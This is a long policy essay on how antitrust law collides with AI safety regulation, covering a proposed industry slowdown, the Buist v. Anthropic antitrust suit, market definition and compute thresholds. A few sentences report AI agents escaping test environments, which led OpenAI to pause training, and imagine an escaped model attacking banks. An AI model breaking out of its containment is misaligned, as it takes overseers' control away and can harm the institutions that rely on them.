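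The EU's antitrust chief thought competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In the same article, a senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

The idea of an exemption predated the essay. On 17 September, Gold (2026) revealed in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year. The exemption had not become law by then.

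President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

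In October the administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a "broad exemption" that would permit a coordinated slowdown, but Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations. An official could reasonably accept the waiver and refuse the exemption, so the dispute is partly about what the companies requested.

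Outside critics also disagreed with the companies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but did not want "a handful" of companies to regulate themselves while racing for market share.

By the end of November, Amodei had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed rules on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, along with a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a slower pace at the frontier. OpenAI also still supported pacing, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

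### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

The plaintiffs rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, making subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

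Price-fixing cases often depend on leaked emails or a cartel member's confession. The Buist plaintiffs have neither. They say the companies made their agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also argue that Amodei would not have asked for a waiver unless he knew the plan was legally risky, and that Altman showed intent by refusing to wait for one.

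The evidence that the companies were in contact is stronger than the evidence of what they agreed. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs must describe facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because rivals may lawfully make similar decisions independently. Altman committed OpenAI to outside evaluators, which doesn't require anyone to delay releasing models. Lehane's statement shows that three of the companies were working together, but they may have been discussing test methods instead of release dates. Musk's support for the essay is even weaker evidence of a commitment by SpaceXAI.

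The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement harmed them. They sued less than a week after the essay, too soon for much evidence of slower progress, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol 12 days later. A delay would support their case only if the agreement caused it. OpenAI paused training in late September after its agents again escaped a test environment, but a company can lawfully make that decision on its own.

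According to Stan, the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The Associated Press reports that they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. US antitrust law generally protects such requests, even when competitors make them together. The plaintiffs object to the companies going ahead without permission.

The four companies did not immediately comment on the suit. By early December there was no reported ruling on whether the claims could proceed.

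The proposed class consists of chatbot subscribers, so if the case needs a relevant market, consumer chatbots are a natural choice. The defendants had 91.7 percent of worldwide visits to AI chatbot websites in May 2026. If they coordinated closely enough to act as one supplier, the HHI would rise from about 3,630 to 8,430. Their share looks much smaller among software developers, where the same four companies' closed models handled only 23 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in one week of July.

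### When a court has to define a market

US courts condemn a few kinds of agreement without defining a market or measuring harm. Under this *per se rule*, competitors who fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers break the law even if their combined market share is small. Judges reserve the rule for agreements that, in their experience, almost always harm competition and do little else.

Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants can point to a benefit to competition, such as a new product that they could not have made separately. The plaintiff can then reply that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit.

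Plaintiffs often show harm by defining a relevant market and proving that the defendants have power in it, but they can sometimes use direct evidence of higher prices or worse products. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against Indiana dentists who had agreed not to give patients' X-rays to insurers. The insurers' difficulty in getting X-rays was enough evidence of harm, so regulators did not have to define the market in detail. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Court confirmed that it may not need to define the market precisely when competitors have agreed not to compete.

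A slowdown could cost customers money even if no company changed its posted prices. If prices kept falling by about 25 percent a month, the rate that Demirer and colleagues' estimate implies, a one-month delay would leave customers paying about a third more for the same ability than they would have without it. This is much more than the 5 to 10 percent price increase used in the hypothetical monopolist test. The one-third figure is close to an upper limit, though, because developers outside the agreement would still release cheaper models.

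No Supreme Court case settles which rule applies to an agreement to slow AI development. In the nearest American precedent, from 1969, the Justice Department accused the big US carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no judge decided whether such an agreement was illegal per se. The case shows that the government has treated joint delay of a technology as an antitrust problem even when nobody fixed a price.

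How courts would treat a slowdown would depend heavily on its terms. If four competitors promised not to train a model above a certain size before 2028, they would directly limit what they could sell, which resembles the output limits that courts condemn per se. Under a common checkpoint, a developer could release a model as soon as it passed the test. This is closer to the safety standards that many industries set, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. Amodei preferred checkpoints because they are harder to evade, and they are probably also easier to defend in court.

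EU law has a similar prohibition on agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleaned diesel exhaust. The companies were able to clean exhaust better than the law required, but had agreed not to compete on doing so. Constantin notes that nobody in Europe could grant the kind of waiver Amodei wants. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exception under EU competition law.

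### Safety as a justification

The most important case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work, and that badly designed buildings and bridges would endanger the public.

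The Court rejected this argument without deciding whether cheap engineering was dangerous. It held that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Congress had already chosen competition, so an industry that considered competition harmful had to ask Congress for an exception. The Court also said it needed no elaborate study of the industry to see that a ban on competitive bidding restricted competition.

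The ruling would defeat the simplest defence of an AI slowdown. If the four companies told a judge that competition makes them build dangerous models too quickly, they would be making almost the same argument as the engineers. The Court's reasoning does not depend on the size of the danger, so it would still apply even though the risk from AI may be much greater than the risk from a bad bridge.

Amodei wrote in his essay that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a plaintiff could use that sentence. It reasonably explains why one company hesitates to slow down alone, but it also describes the attraction of a cartel, in which no company loses customers by offering less because they all offer less.

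The ruling still leaves room for safety agreements that help competition. For example, hospitals might buy more AI services if every developer used the same trusted test, because they could compare products and avoid the worst ones. A judge could count that as a benefit under the rule of reason. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that frontier companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests.

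Antitrust experts disagree about whether antitrust law can take safety into account. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), several said that the rule of reason can already separate real safety work from agreements that only suppress competition. One of them warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another expert said that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids officials from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies.

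### The coverage argument

The case for expecting a conflict between safety and antitrust begins with what an agreement must do to delay a dangerous ability. Suppose its members agree to reach that ability $d$ months later than they otherwise would. The fastest developer outside the agreement is $g$ months behind the members and does not slow down. The world then gets

$$\min(d, g)$$

months of extra time. If members slow down by 12 months and the fastest outsider is 4 months behind, the outsider reaches the ability after 4 months and the other 8 gain nothing. If that outsider joins and the next one is 15 months behind, the agreement gains the full 12 months.

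To get the full benefit, an agreement must therefore include every developer less than $d$ months behind, so a longer slowdown needs more members. These developers are often one another's closest competitors. If they are all in the agreement, customers who want something better may have no alternative. Including them all makes the slowdown effective, but it is then also evidence of market power.

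On current estimates, an agreement among American companies alone would not gain much time. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two", but Mozilla and Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Parekh reports that Amodei accepts this limit. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

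Amodei would also widen the gap by keeping advanced chips from China and cracking down on distillation and the theft of model weights. In the formula, these measures make $g$ larger and allow a longer slowdown. In a competition case, they would weaken some of the companies whose competition holds down American developers' prices.

The "moat-digging" charge is therefore stronger against the whole plan than against an agreement alone. If the four defendants simply slowed down, Meta and the Chinese developers would have more time to catch up, and the leaders' advantage would shrink. That advantage could grow if the government also imposed expensive tests on newcomers or cut off foreign competitors' chips, so Ferguson's suspicion of companies that want both regulation and an exemption makes sense. But wanting both is weak evidence of motive, because someone who sincerely wanted a slowdown would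 also ask for an exemption to let willing companies coordinate and regulation to cover the unwilling ones.

### Four cases

The coverage argument depends on whether developers outside the agreement can match the frontier before the slowdown ends and whether they can hold down members' prices.

| | Outsiders cannot hold down prices | Outsiders can hold down prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot match the frontier** | Effective slowdown, with market power | Effective slowdown, little market power |
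| **Outsiders can match the frontier** | Ineffective slowdown, with market power | Ineffective slowdown, little market power |

The argument holds in the top left. Suppose a customer has engineering problems that only the members' models can solve, no other developer will reach that level for two years, and the members agree to wait one year before improving their models. The agreement delays any new danger by a year, and the customer can't get a better model from anyone else in the meantime. A safety regulator and a competition authority could agree on all of these facts and still reach opposite conclusions about the agreement.

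In the top right, the outsiders are companies that host models, like Together AI and Fireworks. They can't build a dangerous new model, but they can offer a cheap alternative for translation or routine programming. If the members of an agreement charged more for that work, they could lose enough customers to make the increase unprofitable. So the agreement could include everyone who matters for safety and still have little power over most customers.

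Meta suggests what the bottom right might look like. It is not a defendant in Buist, and within about a month of Amodei's essay it had released a model as capable as the leaders' and given away the weights of another. An agreement among the four defendants would barely have delayed that level of ability if Meta kept developing models. The defendants' customers could also have switched to Meta's open-weight model where it was good enough. A court could still object to such an agreement, because the per se rule doesn't require market power.

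The bottom-left case is the worst outcome for the public. A laboratory outside the agreement could build the strongest model in the world and use it only internally. The danger would then arrive as soon as it would have without the agreement, but customers couldn't buy the model and would have to accept slower progress from the members. Something similar could happen with a Chinese developer whose services American banks and hospitals refuse to buy. Both regulators would have reason to oppose the agreement.

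The same agreement can belong in different cells for different customers. The four defendants might have market power over people who use chatbots every day but hardly any over a start-up that sends each request to the cheapest model. Market definition therefore changes the competition half of the argument but not the safety half.

### When partial coverage is enough

The formula assumes that outsiders progress at a speed that doesn't depend on the leaders. But some outsiders train on the outputs of the leaders' models. If the leaders withheld their best models, these followers might slow down too, and an agreement would gain more time than the formula predicts. The agreement could then work without including everyone close to the frontier.

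The formula also fits some dangers better than others. If the danger is that *any* developer reaches a certain ability, one fast outsider can undo the agreement. Accidents are different because each careful developer removes some of the risk. Imagine five developers that each have an independent 2 percent chance a year of a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%.$$

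If four of them cut their own risk to 1 percent and the fifth changes nothing, the total falls to

$$1 - 0.99^4 \times 0.98 \approx 5.9\%.$$

Although the agreement leaves out a frontier developer, it removes more than a third of the risk. It would be worthwhile even if its members did not control the market.

Some safety measures also have little effect on what customers can buy. Companies could agree to let evaluators inspect their internal models, or to warn one another when agents escape a test environment. Even if every frontier developer joined, they could still compete on price, quality and release dates. Their joint participation would be evidence of market power, but they would not be using that power to hold back products. The two definitions therefore conflict much more over limits on the pace of development than over most other safety work.

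The EU antitrust chief's view that competition reduces risk can be right about a model failing but wrong about a model escaping. If half of Europe's banks depend on one model, several good alternatives make its failure less damaging, but they don't prevent an escaped model from attacking those banks. An official who wants more suppliers and one who wants a joint slowdown may be thinking of different accidents.

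### Do companies describe the field differently to different regulators?

A cynical explanation of the dispute is that AI companies call their industry crowded to avoid antitrust action and narrow to get safety rules that suit them. Some evidence supports the first half of this explanation. Microsoft told the CMA that model developers faced growing pressure from new entrants, and CCIA, whose members include Amazon, cited "over 300 competitors" when defending Amazon's deal with Anthropic.

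The evidence for the second half is weaker. In his November essay on safety, Amodei described "a world with a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". That makes the field sound crowded, which matters for safety because many developers need common rules, whereas a single developer's own precautions might be enough. His earlier proposal concerned a narrower group, "frontier AI companies", but he did not claim that there were only four.

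These statements also come from different companies, so Microsoft's description of the market in 2024 can't show that Anthropic was inconsistent in 2026. Even a single company could consistently say both "many firms sell models like ours" and "few firms can train the most dangerous models", because the first claim is about customers' choices and the second is about developers' abilities. Karpf mentions that Anthropic has told investors of a $30 trillion potential market, but that is an estimate of future sales, not of the number of competitors.

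A company would contradict itself only if it gave incompatible answers about the same products at about the same time. SpaceXAI could soon come close to doing this. In its Texas lawsuit, it alleges that general-purpose chatbots are a relevant market in which OpenAI has a share of at least 80 percent. As a defendant in Buist, in California, it would benefit from a much wider market that included coding assistants, search engines and open-weight models, but arguing for that market would conflict with its position in Texas. If it kept to the Texas definition, it would concede that the four alleged members of the agreement supply nearly the whole market.

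The other defendants could argue that a slowdown would not hurt subscribers, because DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Meta would offer something just as good. But if those companies also matched the defendants' most dangerous abilities, a slowdown without them would gain little time. The defendants could answer that these rivals are good enough for ordinary work but still behind on the hardest tasks, and recent comparisons of open and closed models support this. That answer would not rebut the claim that a slowdown would hurt customers who need the strongest models.

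## Proposals for connecting the two definitions

Most proposals to align the two lists of developers more closely adapt methods that officials have used in other industries, such as pesticides and medical supplies. These proposals would keep both definitions but change what officials measure, what they know, or which agreements they approve.

### Competition in research

A competition authority that measures a market by sales will miss a laboratory with no product. US agencies can include such a laboratory by defining a research and development market, which consists of the research aimed at a new or better product and any close substitutes for that research. The agencies called these "innovation markets" until 2017, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Under their 2017 guidelines, they define such a market only when the ability to do the research depends on specialised assets or on characteristics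 of particular firms. In a 2023 case about Illumina's purchase of the test maker Grail, a US appeals court accepted a market that included cancer tests still in development.

The European Commission used a broader version in 2017, when Dow and DuPont, two chemical companies that both made pesticides, merged. *Dow/DuPont* (Kerber, 2018) separates the Commission's concerns about research into two levels. The first is individual "innovation spaces", where both companies were working on similar products and the merged company might drop or delay one of the projects. The second is the whole industry, where the merged company might do less research than the two had done separately. Many firms sold pesticides, but the Commission found only five that did worldwide research at every stage from discovering an ingredient to selling it. It approved the merger on condition that the companies sold DuPont's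 global research organisation. *Understanding the new frontier for merger control and innovation* (Forbes, Hughes and Sangha, 2018) says the Commission had never required such a sale before.

The economic reasoning is simple. Suppose a developer can spend $C$ on a new model that would earn it $V$, of which $T$ would come from customers it took from one rival. By itself, the developer builds the model if $V > C$. If it merges with that rival, it already earns $T$, so it builds the model only if

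$$V - T > C.$$

If $V$ is $12 billion, $T$ is $3 billion and $C$ is $10 billion, the independent developer gains $2 billion from building the model. The merged company would lose $1 billion by building it, so it cancels the project.

A research market for frontier models would probably include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and perhaps some Chinese developers. It would leave out Perplexity and Together AI, which don't carry out large training runs. To measure shares, officials would need each company's research spending, research staff and compute reserved for training. Wilson (2019), in *Innovation Effects in Dow/DuPont*, used patents to see where the two companies' pesticide research overlapped. Patents would be less useful for AI because developers keep many of their methods secret.

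The biggest change would be for a company like Safe Superintelligence. If OpenAI bought it while it still had no sales, the HHI for any product market would stay the same. But if OpenAI had 25 percent of the industry's research compute and Safe Superintelligence had 3 percent, the purchase would add $2 \times 25 \times 3 = 150$ points to the HHI for a research market, more than the 100 that can trigger the US presumption against a merger.

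Critics doubt that officials can predict research this well. RBB Economics' *An innovative leap into the theoretical abyss* calls the concern in Dow/DuPont much broader and more speculative than those in earlier cases. A merged company might avoid repeating the same experiments, or keep more of the profit from its discoveries. Landman (2021), in *From innovation markets to innovation spaces in Europe*, objects that the Commission mostly renamed an old idea.

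In AI, officials would have better evidence of who the rivals are. Nobody knows which laboratory will have the next good idea, but few companies have the chips for a training run above $10^{26}$ operations. Officials would still need evidence that a particular merger would reduce research, such as budgets or plans to close a project. A safety regulator might also welcome the cancellation of a model that a competition authority counted as harm.

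### A separate market for the most capable models

Competition authorities could also keep defining markets by product but limit one to customers whose tasks only the strongest models can do. They would apply the hypothetical monopolist test to those customers alone, so the models these customers use could form a market even if translators and casual users could switch easily.

This would take better data than anyone has published. Officials would need to sort requests by difficulty, then see which models customers chose for each kind of task and how often cheaper models failed. Outages could help too, because they show where customers go when a leading model is unavailable. But they are an imperfect guide to how customers would respond to a lasting price rise, since many will wait for the service to come back.

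Anthropic could look much more powerful in a market limited to demanding tasks. It had 24.5 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in the summer of 2026. If it handled 60 percent of the tokens used for demanding tasks, its market share would rise from 24.5 to 60 percent without any customers switching providers. EU courts usually treat a lasting share above 50 percent as evidence of dominance, which brings extra legal duties. DeepSeek had slightly more of Vercel's tokens than Anthropic but might have only a small share of the narrower market.

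The market might not last long enough to be useful. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in a little over four months, whereas the US government took almost four years to win its search case against Google, from October 2020 to August 2024. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) objects to early intervention partly because the leaders of digital markets can change suddenly. Nokia and BlackBerry once looked unbeatable in mobile phones, but the iPhone and Android made both insignificant.

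In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi worry more about acting too late. Competition officials told them that their agencies had missed or underestimated the forces that made today's largest technology companies dominant. They argue that keeping a market open to challengers is much easier than reopening it later.

Both arguments depend on which companies release each new leading model. If open-weight models catch up every four months but the same two companies always have the next leading model, customers with the hardest tasks never get a third supplier. Officials could then define the market by the difficulty of the tasks instead of naming particular models. They would need several years of relevant data to distinguish this from a market where other companies also take the lead, and few exist so far.

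Even a well-defined market of this kind would not match a safety regulator's list. The market would exclude models that developers use only internally, and the best model for writing software may not be the most useful one for making a weapon.

### Thresholds that move and thresholds on spending

Safety rules could instead use a moving threshold, covering, for example, any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. This would keep the number of covered models fairly steady if Kumar and Manning's forecast is right. The European Commission can already amend the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027.

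A regulator could move a threshold to follow the largest model or to cover the same level of ability each year. The second approach would require lowering the threshold as algorithms improved. The table starts both thresholds at $10^{26}$ operations. It assumes that the largest training run grows fourfold a year and that, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months.

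| | Threshold that follows the largest run | Threshold that follows a fixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| After one year | $4 \times 10^{26}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| After two years | $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ | $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ |

After two years the two thresholds differ by a factor of 128. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took perhaps $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. A new model trained with that much compute would be far below the threshold that follows the largest run but above the one that follows a fixed ability. The first threshold would bring the safety list closer to a list of technological leaders, while the second would add many developers that are far behind the leaders.

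Under a fixed threshold, a developer only needs to know its own compute. If the threshold follows the largest training run, the regulator must know how much compute every leading developer has used, including for internal models. The regulator would also have to announce each year's threshold before developers planned their training, because they don't know their rivals' totals.

The main objection to raising the threshold is that models below it can still be dangerous. Regulators could address this by using two thresholds. Developers of models above a fixed threshold would have basic testing and reporting duties, and only those with models above the moving threshold would have the most expensive duties, such as having outside evaluators inside the company.

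Research spending, the trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, could help connect the definitions. The European Commission can already use it to measure some market shares, so both regulators could use the same audited figure. If the safety trigger were $1 billion a year, Safe Superintelligence could qualify without sales or a reported training run, but only if it spent in one year about a third of the money it had raised by April 2025.

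A spending threshold can miss small developers, so lawmakers could cover any developer that exceeds a threshold for either compute or spending. This would also cover some companies that spend heavily on harmless research.

### Sharing compute, revenue and usage data

Competition authorities and safety regulators could keep their own definitions but share some of their data. Safety regulators receive compute estimates, sometimes before a model exists, and competition authorities can require companies to hand over revenue figures and customer records. With access to some of each other's figures, competition authorities would learn about large new developers earlier, and safety regulators would learn how many businesses relied on each model.

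Connecting the two definitions would first require common units, since Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud partners differently. Companies could use a shared form to report revenue before and after partners take their share, training compute by model, and active business users by country.

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk partly on the basis of how many businesses use it, even if the model, like DeepSeek-V3, is below the EU's compute threshold. DeepSeek may not know how many businesses use its model through Together AI or another host, but the hosts know, and a competition authority studying cloud services could ask them.

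The law limits such exchanges. EU officials can generally use information from an antitrust investigation only for the purpose they collected it for. In the other direction, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires the national authorities that supervise AI products to report annually anything relevant to competition law. This requirement mainly concerns products such as hiring software rather than foundation models.

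Developers might also tell safety regulators less if they expected competition officials to read it. A company that wrote "no rival is within six months of this model" in a safety report would be giving evidence of its own market power. Incident reports are even more sensitive, because regulators depend on companies to disclose accidents that outsiders may never notice. The regulators could reduce this problem by sharing totals for compute, revenue and users, but not test results or incident reports. They would also have to avoid disclosing recent figures to competitors, who could use them to coordinate prices or release dates.

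### Reviewing particular agreements

A company that wants to cooperate with its rivals on safety can request a business review, in which it describes the plan to the US Justice Department and asks whether the department would sue. The department can say that it has no present intention to sue, say that it would sue, or decline to answer. The department had let these reviews lapse but announced on 8 July 2026 that it would restart them, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Return of the DOJ Antitrust Division's Business Review Letters* (2026).

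The department could approve one agreement on specific terms, whereas a general exemption would protect agreements not yet written. The companies would have to say who would take part, what information they would exchange and how long the agreement would last. For a slowdown, officials would also want to know why safety required each company to take part and what alternatives customers would still have. They would therefore consider the safety list and the market list together.

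There is a precedent for doing this quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US antitrust agencies promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes a Justice Department letter that allowed companies to cooperate in distributing protective equipment and medicine. The department attached conditions and stressed that the emergency was unlikely to recur often. AI companies that wanted to coordinate over every new generation of models would find it harder to argue that their circumstances were rare.

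OpenAI and Anthropic, which tested each other's publicly released models in 2025, could use a letter to extend that work. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of antitrust scrutiny. The department could allow tests of unreleased models on condition that the testers did not pass on prices or launch dates. Companies are also unsure what the law allows in smaller exchanges. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models but didn't know how much they could lawfully share.

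A pause would be much harder to approve. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) compares several versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous abilities. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. If they all sign a contract to stop, a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output. A third option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for leaving, are also evidence of an agreement.

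A letter's biggest weakness is that it doesn't bind anyone else. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) limits it to the department's intentions on the day it is issued, and the department remains free to sue later. Subscribers like those in *Buist* and state attorneys general could also sue. An existing law on joint research gives companies some protection by guaranteeing them the rule of reason and letting them limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. Felstead points out that the law excludes agreements to restrict output, so it could help with joint testing but not with a pause. He would prefer a law that required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he doesn't expect Congress to pass one soon.

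Agencies can also publish general guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and are writing new ones. CEI, a free-market think tank, wants the new version to include a safe harbour for AI safety work, meaning a description of agreements that the agencies would normally not challenge. The 2000 guidelines had a safe harbour for joint research, which applied if at least three other independent research efforts could do comparable work.

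That old rule would suit joint testing better than a slowdown. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI tested models together, they might qualify by pointing to Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as capable outsiders. If the four agreed to slow down, those outsiders could make the slowdown ineffective. Including them would make the agreement more useful for safety, but it would no longer qualify.

### What antitrust experts told the Chamber of Commerce

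In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published a survey on whether agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities need special protection. The Chamber surveys a panel of 29 experts, who answer anonymously. Most are former leaders of the US antitrust agencies. The panel also includes professors and the economist Carl Shapiro, who wrote the reply on critical loss with Michael Katz. Its members come from both Republican and Democratic administrations, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2025).

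The Chamber printed seven answers. Six rejected an exemption, and four of those six favoured guidance or thought it might help. Two of the four mentioned business review letters. The seventh wanted "an exemption or guidance" for any explicit coordination.

One of the six argued that the big developers had already shown they would not put safety first, and preferred regulation in advance to cooperation between them. Another preferred guidance because the technology may soon make a rule obsolete, and agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. A supporter of review letters wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

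These are informed opinions, but the survey can't show how common they are among antitrust lawyers. Many panel members have advised companies, and because they are anonymous, readers can't check whether any work for an AI developer. The question also offered only two options, one of which combined an exemption with guidance. Someone who wanted guidance but strongly opposed an exemption had no suitable choice, and several respondents said so or qualified their answers.

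Opponents of an exemption can still see value in structured cooperation. Hanley and Rao distrust the companies' request, but they also proposed a way to organise safety talks until the government takes the lead.

### The case for keeping the definitions separate

A single definition would be simpler, but it could subject companies to rules that don't fit them. Moonshot AI may have trained a model above the EU's compute threshold. If crossing that threshold also created a presumption of market power, Moonshot could have to defend itself as a dominant company even if it sold almost nothing in Europe. Conversely, if Perplexity came to dominate AI search, a merged definition might require it to test models for weapons risks even though it rents them from other developers who have already tested them.

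The two kinds of regulator also have good reasons to accept different errors. Let $p$ be the probability that a company has the problem a regulator is looking for. Let $a$ be the cost of wrongly including a company and $b$ the cost of missing one. The regulator should include the company if the expected cost of leaving it out is higher than the expected cost of including it:

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

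Suppose a needless safety test does 1 unit of harm to society and a missed danger does 99. The regulator should then test every company with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If wrongly treating a company as a monopolist is as harmful as missing a real one, a competition authority should act only when the probability that a company is a monopolist is above 50 percent. A merged definition would have to use one cutoff for both purposes, and would either miss dangerous developers or classify many companies without market power as monopolists.

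It would also give developers a reason to hide information. A company that reports a large training run today takes on safety duties. If the same report could also lead to a monopoly case, the company would gain more by choosing a low estimate within the EU's permitted margin of error.

Supporters of closer links can reply that regulators can still use each other's evidence. A high training budget can help show that a company is a serious research competitor, even though it doesn't prove market power. Lawmakers could also state in each law that a designation under it is not evidence of a violation of the other. Without such a rule, a plaintiff might use the label "large frontier developer" to suggest to a jury that OpenAI dominates its market, although the label doesn't depend on market share.
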